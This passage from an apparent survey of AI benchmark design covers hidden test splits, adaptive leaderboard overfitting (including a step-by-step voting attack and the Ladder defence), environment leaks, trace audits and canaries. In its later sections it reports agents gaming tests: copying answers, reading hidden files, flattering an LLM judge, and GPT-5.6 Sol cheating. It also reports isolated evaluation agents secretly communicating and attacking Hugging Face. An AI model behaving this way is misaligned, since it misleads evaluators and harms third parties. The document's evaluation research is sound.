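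The simplest way to create a hidden track is to draw instances at random. This fails when instances have a common source. Suppose each source incident produced *m* instances and the designer hides a share *h* of all instances at random. The chance that a hidden instance has at least one public sibling is about

1 − *h*<sup>*m*−1</sup>.

With six instances per incident, roughly the number in *SIR-Bench*, and 30% of instances hidden at random, a hidden instance has a 99.8% chance of sharing its incident with at least one public instance. A developer could therefore do well by learning the public incidents. *NitiBench+* has at most two items per question, but a purely random draw would still have put the other item from a test item's pair in the public track about 30% of the time. Akarajaradwong and colleagues therefore avoided placing items with the same question in opposite tracks.

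A shared template can leak in the same way, since a developer who works it out from public instances knows most of what a hidden instance will contain. A shared run is worse, because if a designer injects a failure by editing a recorded run whose clean original is public, a developer can find the fault by comparing the two. *CatchBench* planted its faults in runs from existing collections, so a hidden version would need new recordings.

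Designers can avoid these leaks by splitting groups instead of instances:

1. Record what each instance came from, including its incident, template, run and component versions.
2. Decide which of these the hidden track should treat as new.
3. Put instances that share any of them in the same group, and merge groups that overlap.
4. Assign whole groups to tracks, balancing the tracks for difficulty and provenance tier where possible.
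5. Search for near-duplicates that ended up in different tracks.

Sometimes the third step puts every instance in one group. All 600 AgentDojo panels in Zhang and colleagues' study contain the same new tool, so no split of them could test whether a method works with other tools. In that case, the designer has to collect more varied instances or make a narrower claim.

### When public and hidden scores disagree

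*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares public and hidden scores in a competition on the contest platform Codabench. Teams had to improve a group of agents that answers questions about industrial equipment, such as which faults a cooling machine's sensors can detect. They could change how the system plans its work in the planning track, and how it carries out a fixed plan in the execution track. All teams used the same language model.

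The "public" scores came from 11 development questions that no participant saw. Teams submitted code and received a total score with some diagnostic feedback. After the deadline, the organisers ran each team's best entry on 11 further questions. The table compares the two rankings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when the order is the same, 0 when there is no relationship and −1 when the order is reversed.

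| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores among them | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| ρ between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 (*p* = 0.71) |

Thirteen teams are too few to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance. The *p*-value of 0.71 means only that the test did not detect a relationship. An approximate 95% interval for ρ runs from −0.6 to 0.5, so the data are compatible with a moderate positive relationship or a strong negative one. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, a sample of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about 40% of the time.

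The scores themselves were also coarse. One question was worth 9 points, and the leading execution team fell from eight correct answers to five. For a team that can answer 55% of such questions, a score based on 11 of them has a standard error of about 15 points. If the teams' true abilities have a standard deviation of *s* and the standard error is *e*, two equally good tests of the same ability would have an expected correlation of about

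*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

With *s* = 10 and *e* = 15, the expected correlation is only 0.31. This calculation is rough because it treats the questions as independent and equally hard, but it shows that public and hidden rankings could easily disagree even if both sets of questions measured the same thing. Under the same assumptions, raising the expected correlation to 0.8 would take about 100 questions in each set.

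The similar wording of the questions also suggests noise rather than a real change in what the test measured. Patel and colleagues describe the hidden questions as coming from unseen classes of equipment, but their full list shows close variants of the development questions. One development question covers a machine's events in June 2020, for instance, and its hidden counterpart covers those in the first week of that month.

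The public scores couldn't separate the teams. In the planning track, an entry equivalent to the organisers' starter template reached the top public score of 72.73%. The hidden track could do little to correct this, because the hidden score counted for 30% in the official formula and the public score for 60%. A designer who trusts the hidden track more should base the final ranking on it alone.

### Objections to secrecy

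Benchmark designers have good reason to hide some instances. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite GSM1k, a private remake of a public arithmetic test, on which several families of models scored up to 13% lower than on the original. But secrecy makes a benchmark harder to check. Researchers found the label errors described in earlier sections because they could read the items, and a hidden set with the same errors could rank systems wrongly for years.

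Outsiders can estimate the error rate of the hidden labels from the public track if the host draws both tracks from the same pool and labels them in the same way. A reviewer who checks 100 random public items and finds four wrong labels can put the rate at between about 2% and 10%. This estimate doesn't show which hidden labels are wrong, so an independent auditor should also read the hidden items under a confidentiality agreement, relabel a random sample and publish the rate of disagreement. For a system-level benchmark, the auditor also needs the traces and the solo runs of each component, because the labels depend on them.

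Secrecy also gives the host power. ARC Prize decides which models to test, requires commercial APIs to earn more than $10 million a month and bases each score on a single run costing at most $10,000. It also accepts donations from companies whose models it tests. To limit this conflict of interest, it discloses its donors, excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from decisions about it, publishes its testing software and doesn't let sponsors delay results. Three outside academics review the policy but not individual results, so they might notice an unfair rule but probably not a wrong answer key or a faulty run.

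Secure testing can also remove the parts of a system that a benchmark is meant to test. ARC Prize turns off web search to protect its tasks, which is reasonable for puzzles, but a benchmark for failures between a model and its search tool can't do this. Its host would need to build a closed copy of the web pages and services the agent uses, and then show that failures in the copy resemble those in the real environment.

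Finally, developers can learn about a hidden set without seeing it, which Chollet and colleagues call "knowledge overfitting". If the private tasks closely resemble the public ones, a model with enough training on public material can do well on both without memorising any private task. Their evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave it grids of plain numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching the colours in the public ARC materials. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC data. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much this affected the score or tell whether it was intentional.

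It's debatable whether such learning is a flaw. If a model has learned to solve ARC-style puzzles, a good score on new instances accurately measures that skill, but it isn't evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar kinds of problem. ARC Prize responded by changing the format to interactive games, which also made scores harder to compare with earlier ones.

Two uses of a hidden track conflict here. Akarajaradwong and colleagues need the hidden track to resemble the public one, because otherwise a gap between the scores might only reflect a difference in difficulty. Chollet and colleagues need the tracks to differ so that public practice doesn't prepare a model for the hidden test. A designer with enough instances can have two hidden tracks, one that matches the public track and a second with new families, mechanisms or combinations. A system that does well on the public track but badly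 on the matched one has probably memorised public instances. If it does well on both but badly on the second hidden track, it has learned the benchmark's kind of problem but not the wider skill, unless that track is simply harder. Designers can check whether it is harder by running systems whose developers had no access to the public track.

Releasing a hidden set after it is retired answers many of the objections to secrecy. Anyone can then check the labels, compare the items with the published hashes and rerun old systems that are still available. But the host has to pay for a replacement set, and any errors are discovered only after people have relied on the scores.

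## How repeated scoring overfits a hidden test set

A developer who collects enough scores on a hidden test set can raise a system's result on it without seeing any instances or improving the system at anything else. *Adaptive overfitting* is a gain that comes from using earlier scores on the same test set and doesn't carry over to new instances.

### Recovering answers from scores

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes/no questions, such as whether a given trace contains a system-level failure.

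1. The developer submits 100 sets of random answers. Each set gets about 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5.
2. The developer keeps the sets that scored above 50. There will be about 46 of them, with an average score of 54.3.
3. For each question, the developer takes the majority answer among the kept sets, and submits the result.

A kept set answers any one question correctly with probability 0.543, only slightly better than guessing, but voting combines these small advantages. Out of 46 votes, about 25 are right on average, two more than half, with a standard deviation of 3.4, so the majority is right about 72% of the time. On new questions the same method scores 50%, because the kept sets are still random there.

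The attack also works when the host runs the system and the developer never sees the questions. The developer submits a program that computes each answer from a hash of the question's text, so the answers look random but stay the same across submissions.

| Random sets submitted | Vote's score on the hidden test | Score on new questions | Gain in points | Largest error expected for as many fixed submissions |
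|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 50% | 22 | 20 points |
| 300 | 85% | 50% | 35 | 22 points |
| 1,000 | 97% | 50% | 47 | 23 points |

The last column comes from a standard result for submissions that developers choose before they see any scores. Hoeffding's inequality says that a score on *n* instances differs from the system's true score by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2ε²*n*). For *k* submissions, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most *k* times as large. Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives

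ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*)).

With 100 instances and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 14 points for one submission and 25 points for 10,000. It grows slowly because *k* appears only inside a logarithm.

The vote breaks this limit even though only the final submission depends on earlier scores. Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the developer chooses the answers independently of the test instances, and the vote uses answers selected by their scores on those instances.

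To cover this case, the calculation has to include every submission the developer might have made. If each of *k* scores can take 101 values, a developer who follows a fixed procedure could end up with any of 101<sup>*k*</sup> final submissions. Putting that number in place of *k* gives a limit that grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*) instead of √(ln *k*/*n*). For 100 submissions on 100 instances, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it provides no useful guarantee. Blum and Hardt prove that the voting attack achieves a gain of order √(*k*/*n*), so a better calculation could not eliminate this growth.

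Participants have received roughly 10,000 scores on ARC-AGI-1's 100 private tasks, according to ARC Prize's report on its 2024 competition. If they had fixed all their programs in advance, we could be 95% confident that every score was within 25 percentage points of the program's true accuracy. They didn't, so we don't have even that weak guarantee.

The count alone doesn't prove that anyone overfitted. An answer in ARC is a whole grid, and a random grid is almost never right, so random programs would all score zero and reveal nothing. As *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes, having many possible answers reduces the bias that reuse can produce. The scores were also spread over many teams. A team could more realistically have overfitted by trying many variants of a working program and keeping whichever scored best.

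### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt propose revealing less about the test scores to competitors. Their Ladder algorithm scores submissions by error rate, so lower is better, and the host chooses a step size η before the competition starts.

1. Before the first submission, set the reported best error to infinity.
2. When a submission arrives, calculate its error on the hidden test.
3. If this error is below the reported best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and make it the new reported best.
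4. Otherwise, leave the reported best unchanged.
5. Return the reported best to the developer.

With a step of 5 points, submissions with errors of 40%, 38%, 33%, 31% and 27% would produce the replies 40%, 40%, 35%, 35% and 25%. The developer learns only that the second submission didn't beat the first by more than 5 points, not that it was slightly better.

The algorithm works because the reported best can fall only about 1/η times, and the times and values of those falls determine every reply. There are therefore far fewer possible sequences of replies than 101<sup>*k*</sup>, and far fewer submissions that the developer might have made. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of these submissions gives a sampling error of about √(ln(*k*/η)/(η*n*)). The step adds an error of up to η. A larger step reduces the sampling error but increases the error from the step. Ignoring logarithms, the two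 balance when η is about *n*<sup>−1/3</sup>, and the total error is of the same order. Halving it takes about eight times as many instances, compared with four times for a single fixed submission.

The guarantee covers only the best score so far. With high probability, the reported best is close to the true error of the best system submitted so far, but the developer learns little about the others. This restriction makes the guarantee possible. Blum and Hardt cite proofs that, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard to compute, no efficient method can accurately score many more than *n*² adaptively chosen submissions.

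The guarantee is too weak to use for small tests. With the constants in the proof, 100 submissions on 100 instances give a limit of more than 70 points, and lowering it to 10 points takes tens of thousands of instances. These are worst-case figures from a simple proof, and the algorithm may do much better in practice.

Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, by requiring each new record to beat the old one by at least one standard error of the difference. In a simulated attack on 4,000 random labels, an ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from picking the best of the random submissions. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle data-science contest and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay shows that the Ladder does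 little harm to an honest ranking, but not that ordinary teams would have overfitted without it.

### Benchmarks with many criteria

The Ladder depends on each record making the next one harder to set. This changes when a benchmark reports several scores and users weigh them differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, September 2026) gives an example with two criteria, which could be two failure modes.

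| System, in order of submission | Failures from outdated memory | Failures from unwanted permissions | A weighting under which it is the best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | Any, as the first submission |
| B | 40% | 40% | Equal weights |
| C | 90% | 10% | Permissions only |

Each system sets a record under some weighting, although none beats an earlier one on both criteria. Allouah and Duchi define *frontier capacity* as the length of the longest sequence of systems in which each beats all earlier ones by a given margin under some permitted weighting. This capacity grows in proportion to the number of criteria if users may look at only one criterion at a time, and exponentially if they may combine criteria in any proportions.

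A large frontier capacity gives a developer many chances to extract information. In the proof, the developer submits a sequence of systems, each of which is certain to be the best under its own weighting. The developer can slightly change each system's answers so that its score depends on a property of the hidden instances. Since the system is the best so far, the leaderboard has to report its score, which reveals the property. The developer can use this information to choose the next query, so the leaderboard ends up responding to the long series of adaptive queries that the Ladder avoids.

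The result is a sharp change, or "phase transition", in how large the test has to be for a fixed accuracy over *k* submissions:

- With a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows in proportion to ln *k*.
- Once the number of criteria exceeds some constant times ln *k*, the required size grows in proportion to √*k*.

Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions roughly doubles the required test set size in the first case and multiplies it by ten in the second. The √*k* growth remains even if the host only names an approximately best system and returns no scores. The theorem doesn't give a usable value for the constant, so a designer can't use it to calculate how many failure modes are too many. The theorem also describes the worst case, in which the developer is trying to exploit the leaderboard.

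Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four real language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They split each benchmark's questions into a part for choosing two existing models, a part for repeated scoring and a held-out part. They built "routers", programs that use a random rule to send each question to one of the two models. After submitting thousands of routers, they combined the promising ones by vote.

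They compared two forms of restricted feedback. With *Pareto feedback*, the attacker sees a router's score on each task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. With *scalar feedback*, the attacker sees a router's overall score only when it sets a new record. A "false winner" is a final router that ranks first against the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

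| Benchmark | Routers submitted | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |

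The score gap is the largest difference, at any point during an attack, between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions. The table gives its 90th percentile over 250 trials. No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial.

Per-task scores made the attack stronger on all four benchmarks, but the attack also worked with a single score, producing a false winner on LiveBench in three out of four trials with only 2,048 submissions. On HELM Capabilities, requiring a router to improve by more than half a percentage point lowered the rate of false winners to 66.8% with Pareto feedback and 8.4% with scalar feedback. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development produces false winners.

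The finding is a problem for failure benchmarks, because there are good reasons to score each failure mode and provenance tier separately. Suppose the 100 yes/no questions in the first example cover ten failure modes with ten questions each, and the host returns a score for each mode. A developer who submits the same 100 random sets and votes within each mode will get about 98% of the answers right, up from 72% with only the total, because each answer makes up a larger share of a ten-question score. The host can avoid most of this problem by returning only an overall score during development and publishing the breakdown only for each developer's final entry.

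### Evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle

Reusing test sets has done less damage in practice than the theory allows. For years, researchers tuned image-recognition models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs. Recht and colleagues later built new test sets using the original procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. It attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new photographs, not to adaptive overfitting. The ranking of the ImageNet models hardly changed.

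Kaggle contests provide similar evidence. Teams see their results on a public part of the test during the contest, and a private part decides the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two across more than a hundred contests and found that public rankings predicted private ones well. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, write that both results deeply surprised them. Most of them work for Kaggle and have an interest in defending competitions, but Allouah and Duchi, who warn about test reuse, describe the findings similarly.

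Blum and Hardt suggest as an explanation that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder without knowing it.

Some contests do show large gaps. In *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which has not been peer reviewed, Bönisch and Losaria put the average difference between public and private scores at 5–10%. One of their extreme cases is a contest to forecast Walmart sales. Several leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because they expected sales to rise in June, as in earlier years. The private data came from later dates, when sales didn't follow that pattern, and those teams fell in the ranking. The gap therefore reflects both overfitting and a real change in sales.

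Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, describes a cleaner case from a contest to measure muscles in ultrasound images. The contest had 103 public and 206 private images, and Kooklan compared how 65 changes to his own entries affected their public and private scores.

| Changes | Number | Same direction on both parts |
|---|---|---|
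| All | 65 | 45 (69%) |
| Public effect of at least 0.01 | 29 | 23 (79%) |
| Public effect below 0.003 | 21 | 12 (57%) |
| Late corrections | 20 | 9 (45%) |

In Kooklan's analysis of his own entries, large changes mostly carried over to the private score, while late corrections did no better than chance. The corrections in his main entry improved its public score by 0.00921 and worsened its private score by 0.00025. He estimates that a late correction needed a public effect of about 0.011 to 0.017 to be distinguishable from chance, but he chose most of them on effects of 0.002 to 0.004. The evidence comes from one person, and many of the changes are related. Still, the Ladder's margin should produce this pattern, since the large changes were the ones worth reacting to.

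The loss came partly from picking the best of about 20 corrections, a bias known as the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the same term for the bias that arises when developers try many configurations of a language-model system on a benchmark and report the best one. The effect can be large on a small test. If twenty systems each have a true accuracy of 50% and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 59% on a 100-instance test.

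Chance can also reverse a ranking without overfitting. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Harsh Patel (2026) reports that his best private score in a reasoning-puzzle contest was 0.860, from an entry that scored only 0.844 on the public part. A reference entry had the best public score, 0.856, but scored 0.832 on the private part, a drop Patel attributes to overfitting. All the scores he lists are multiples of 0.004, which suggests that each part had 250 puzzles and that the two entries were three puzzles apart on the public part and seven on the private part. If exactly one of the two entries is right on 10% of the puzzles, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about five puzzles, or 2 percentage points, so the reversal is too small to distinguish overfitting from luck.

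### Why small failure benchmarks are at greater risk

The reassuring evidence comes from tests that differ from a typical failure benchmark in several ways, most obviously in size. The public part of the Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt replayed had 3,600 instances, so chance typically moves a score of 50% by less than 1 point. With 100 instances, chance typically moves it by 5 points, so developers will see many apparent improvements that aren't real. The effective size is even smaller if several instances come from the same incident or template.

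A benchmark is also harder to exploit by random guessing when each question has more possible answers. ImageNet has a thousand categories, whereas a failure benchmark often has only two, failure and no failure. Requiring submissions to identify the agent and step responsible increases the number of possible answers.

Failure benchmarks also tend to report many criteria, unlike contests with one overall score. An automated search can submit thousands of configurations of prompts, memory and tools without a person judging which gains are worth pursuing. Ignoring small improvements may have protected ImageNet from overfitting, but a search program would have to be written to do this.

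Finally, the ImageNet result concerns how the models ranked, and their accuracy was lower on the new photographs. That drop matters little to someone who only wants the best model. But a company deciding whether a system is safe to deploy needs the actual failure rate, because an accurate ranking is little help if every system fails more often than its score suggests.

### Comparing the remedies

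**Limiting submissions** is the simplest remedy, and it weakens the voting attack. In the 100-question example, allowing 25 random sets instead of 100 cuts the gain from 22 points to about 12. A limit per team works only if teams can't open extra accounts. It also doesn't reduce the winner's curse across teams, because the host will still announce the best of many entries.

Rounding scores does little on its own to prevent this overfitting. If the host rounded every score in the example to the nearest 10, the developer could keep the 14 to 18 sets that rounded up to 60, and a vote among those sets would still be right about 73% of the time. Fewer sets round up to 60 than score above 50, but they score higher on average.

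Reporting a score only when it sets a record is more effective, since only about five of 100 random sets of answers would do so, and the developer would have few sets left to combine. The rule needs a minimum margin, as in the Ladder, because otherwise a developer who can see the questions could change one answer at a time and keep each change that set a record. For several criteria, Allouah and Duchi propose a "Frontier Ladder", which adds random noise and releases a system's scores only when it beats the previous best by a margin under some weighting of the criteria. A simpler option is to fix one weighting in advance. All these methods hide small but real improvements, and developers can't use them to find out why a system failed, so they need the public track for that.

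Hoeffding's inequality applies again when a host scores systems on new instances, provided that developers submit their final systems before seeing any scores on those instances. If a host picks ten finalists on the old test and scores each once on 100 new instances, all ten scores will be within 17 points of their true values with 95% confidence, however heavily the developers used the old test. That margin is wide, and narrowing it to 5 points would take about 1,200 instances.

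Even 100 new instances of system-level failures may take a lot of work to find. At the rate in Zhang and colleagues' study, it would take about 5,000 panels. A host with so few can choose the finalists on the old test, with limited submissions and coarse scores, and save the new instances for the final comparison.

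## Leaks through the test environment

Even if a benchmark's host hides every instance and returns few scores, the test environment can still leak the answers. Unlike a model that sees only a question, an agent needs files to read, programs to run and often a web connection, and any of these may give it the answer or a way to score well without doing the task.

In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) treat the environment as part of the test. An agent tested on finding security flaws, they write, may find one in the benchmark more easily than the one in the task. They argue that current benchmarks of this kind rely almost entirely on the agent's training to keep it on task, and they recommend barriers outside the agent, such as storing the answers where the agent can't access them.

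Designers can test those barriers by telling an agent to cheat. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest calling an environment effectively secure if the agent hasn't broken it after spending a fixed budget, such as $10,000. The result holds only for that agent and budget, so designers have to repeat the test when stronger models appear.

### Where answers leak

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* sorts leaks by the part of the benchmark that causes them. The paper calls each one an *exposure*.

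| Exposure source | Design fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer source | The solution is public and the task shows where it came from | A repair task identifies the published fix | Remove identifying details or block the source |
| Hidden state | The agent can read files or settings that it shouldn't see | Hidden tests sit in the agent's workspace | Keep them on a separate machine |
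| Generation mechanism | The software that built the instances left a pattern | Variables appear in causal order when the task is to work out which causes which | Vary or hide the pattern |
| Interaction feedback | The evaluator's replies reveal the target | Error messages narrow down the answer | Return less information |
| Evaluation pipeline | The grader gives credit for work that doesn't deserve it | An empty submission gets full marks | Check submissions and reset the grader between runs |

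The permission ordering that gave a perfect score in *CatchBench* was a generation fault, and the voting attack in the previous section exploits feedback.

Language-model graders add another weakness because they can reward style. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that revised its own prompt to improve its scores. After one revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

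Stored state can also make the labels of a system-level benchmark wrong. In the bank example, configuration 10 authorises Bob but contains no record of the account BoA. If the harness doesn't clear the memory left by an earlier run of configuration 01, the agent may still have access to the BoA record and let Bob use the account. Configuration 10 then fails, so the designer discards the panel and doesn't count a real interaction.

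Separate runs can also influence each other directly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. The evaluation itself produced a system-level failure, since it was not set up as a multi-agent test.

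### Auditing traces for shortcuts

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* looks for exposures in traces after the runs have finished. Its audit has five steps.

1. Establish from the benchmark's documents what the task requires, what the agent may use, what should stay hidden and how scoring works.
2. Use software to pick out events that might matter, such as a read of a private file.
3. Ask a language model, usually GPT-5.5, whether each event shows an exposure, whether the agent used it and whether the grader gave credit for the result.
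4. Check the model's citations against the trace, the submission and the grading record.
5. Where a score without the shortcut is available, subtract it from the score with the shortcut.

A finding means that the score is misleading, whether or not the agent cheated. An empty submission that gets full marks produces a finding, even though the agent did nothing wrong. If an agent opens a hidden file but doesn't use it, there is no finding.

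The researchers audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. The table breaks down the range of 0% to 67.0% mentioned in the first section.

| Traces audited | With a finding | How the traces were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 331 of 494 (67.0%) | Passing runs only |
| AutoLab | 24 of 36 (66.7%) | Not preselected as suspicious |
| Three SWE-bench versions, Terminal-Bench and WildClawBench | 55 of 478 (11.5%) | Preselected as suspicious |
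| Four other groups with findings | 21 of 557 (3.8%) | Not preselected as suspicious |
| Five groups without findings | 0 of 820 | Not preselected as suspicious |

These rates are not estimates of prevalence. The results from the five preselected groups can't be generalized to ordinary runs on the same benchmarks, although the audit's low confirmation rate, about one in nine suspicions, is still informative. The Frontier Science figure leaves out 466 failed runs, and the 331 findings are 34% of all 960 runs. Four of the five groups without findings are internal test suites, so outsiders can't easily check them.

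The audit also misses cases. On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science traces, the model flagged 31 for copying from the source paper, and 29 of those flags were correct, a precision of 0.94. It missed 9 of the 38 real cases, a recall of 0.76. Copying is relatively easy to recognise. Faults in the generator or the grader can leave code that looks competent and ordinary, and the audit's recall for those faults is unknown.

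The last step produced a score difference in only five cases, and the differences ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the five use figures published by another benchmark's designers, and one is a probe that the researchers built themselves. The Frontier Science gap of 0.447 is the difference in score between runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the remaining runs (0.403). The paper describes this as the effect of removing access to the answer, but the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Rerunning the same tasks with the source blocked would be better evidence.

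### Canaries

A *canary* is a distinctive value that the task doesn't require, placed where its appearance would reveal a leak. Designers put canaries in training data and test environments.

The use of canary strings to keep benchmarks out of training data goes back to BIG-bench, a language-model benchmark from 2022. Its designers put a unique string in their files so that developers could filter those files out. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data included some document containing it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, reports that several models can reproduce it, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

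The post concludes that the companies trained on benchmark material. That may be right, but the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation, so a model can learn it without training on any test questions. One commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google filters out text containing benchmark questions, whether or not the string is present.

*AgentFairBench* has a more precise procedure. The maintainers search each submitted trace for a 28-character token and flag near matches with up to about four changed characters. False alarms should be rare, since none of 528 clean strings triggered the check, and the closest had a similarity of 0.308 against a threshold of 0.85.

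A real hit would be harder to interpret, because Morla and colleagues attach the token to every private item but also publish it in their public repository. They would infer a leak of the private items only if the model's developers never had access to the repository, which is difficult to establish for a model trained on web pages. Using a different, unpublished token for the private items would distinguish a leak of those items from training on the repository.

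Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend placing random canary values in files and infrastructure that an honest agent has no reason to read. An agent that repeats one has reached something it shouldn't have, so they would no longer trust its score. *AgentLSD* (2026), a benchmark for security agents, plants such decoys and logs every contact with them. It also checks that each decoy reaches its intended channel, which matters because a decoy that no agent could encounter would never record a contact.

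*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes adding a test case whose reference answer honest analysis cannot reach. An agent that gives this answer probably got it from the answer key. The paper says that one such case per suite detects the whole class of leaks, including those through unknown routes. This is too optimistic, because the agent may not copy the answer to that case. If it copies a random 20% of its answers, one such case misses the leak 80% of the time, and ten miss it 11% of the time.

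A hit is therefore much stronger evidence than a miss. Suppose that 20% of runs reach hidden files, that the canary detects 30% of those runs, and that one in 1,000 of the other runs sets it off by accident. A hit then raises the probability that a run reached hidden files from 20% to about 99%, while a miss lowers it only to about 15%. Even a true hit doesn't show that the run used what it accessed, so someone still has to read the trace to find out whether the score is misleading. In a team of agents, they also need the trace to see which agent found the value and which ones only passed it on.

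### Reading run records beside scores

Leaks raise scores and faults in the environment can lower them, but readers cannot detect either from the score alone. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of both from published evaluations. Some agents found the answers online, while others failed because a tool was missing, the grader had a bug or the model refused the task. Most benchmarks record a refusal as an ordinary failure, although it is weak evidence of what the model can do.

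The researchers' main case is the airline part of tau-bench, in which an agent must serve a simulated customer and follow company policy. They examined runs by 13 agents, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. They used language models to judge from the run records whether the grader should have accepted each result, then checked each flagged task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had a reference answer that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

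Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the removed tasks. The errors appear to be real, but the search began with tasks that agents failed, so it was unlikely to find errors that made tasks too easy. The corrected score may therefore be too high. A fairer check would also examine a random sample of tasks that agents passed.

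The records also showed differences between agents that did not appear in their overall scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matters more for a failure benchmark than their similar overall scores.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting a behaviour separately among passing and failing runs. If nearly all attempts to cheat occur in runs that fail anyway, cheating barely inflates the score. The Frontier Science audit doesn't allow this comparison because it covers only passing runs.

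Language models have to read most of these records, and their judgements can be unreliable too. Kirgis and colleagues argue that recognising a specific behaviour in a record is easier than completing a long task. The recall of 0.76 on Frontier Science suggests that a model judge is useful but still needs human checks. The record must also be complete, including the agent's instructions and what the grader received. Abdelnabi and colleagues advise collecting it from outside the agent's environment so that the agent can't alter it.

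### Counting failed, cheating and invalid runs

After reading the records, designers have to decide what to do with runs that used a shortcut. The table applies three possible rules to the Frontier Science runs, which included 163 honest successes (*s*), 466 honest failures (*f*) and 331 successes through a shortcut (*c*).

| Treatment of shortcut runs | Success rate | Frontier Science |
|---|---|---|
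| Count as failures | *s* / (*s* + *f* + *c*) | 17.0% |
| Discard | *s* / (*s* + *f*) | 25.9% |
| Count as successes | (*s* + *c*) / (*s* + *f* + *c*) | 51.5% |

If the labels are right, the success rate without shortcuts would lie between the first and last figures. Discarding the runs with shortcuts assumes that they would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest. If agents take shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, discarding those runs makes the test easier.

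METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness.

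| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which explains the very wide interval. Counting them as failures gives 11.3 hours, but a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly, so this figure partly reflects the model's tendency to cheat. METR adds that the prompts and task wording can affect this tendency. It considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead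 of its rivals.

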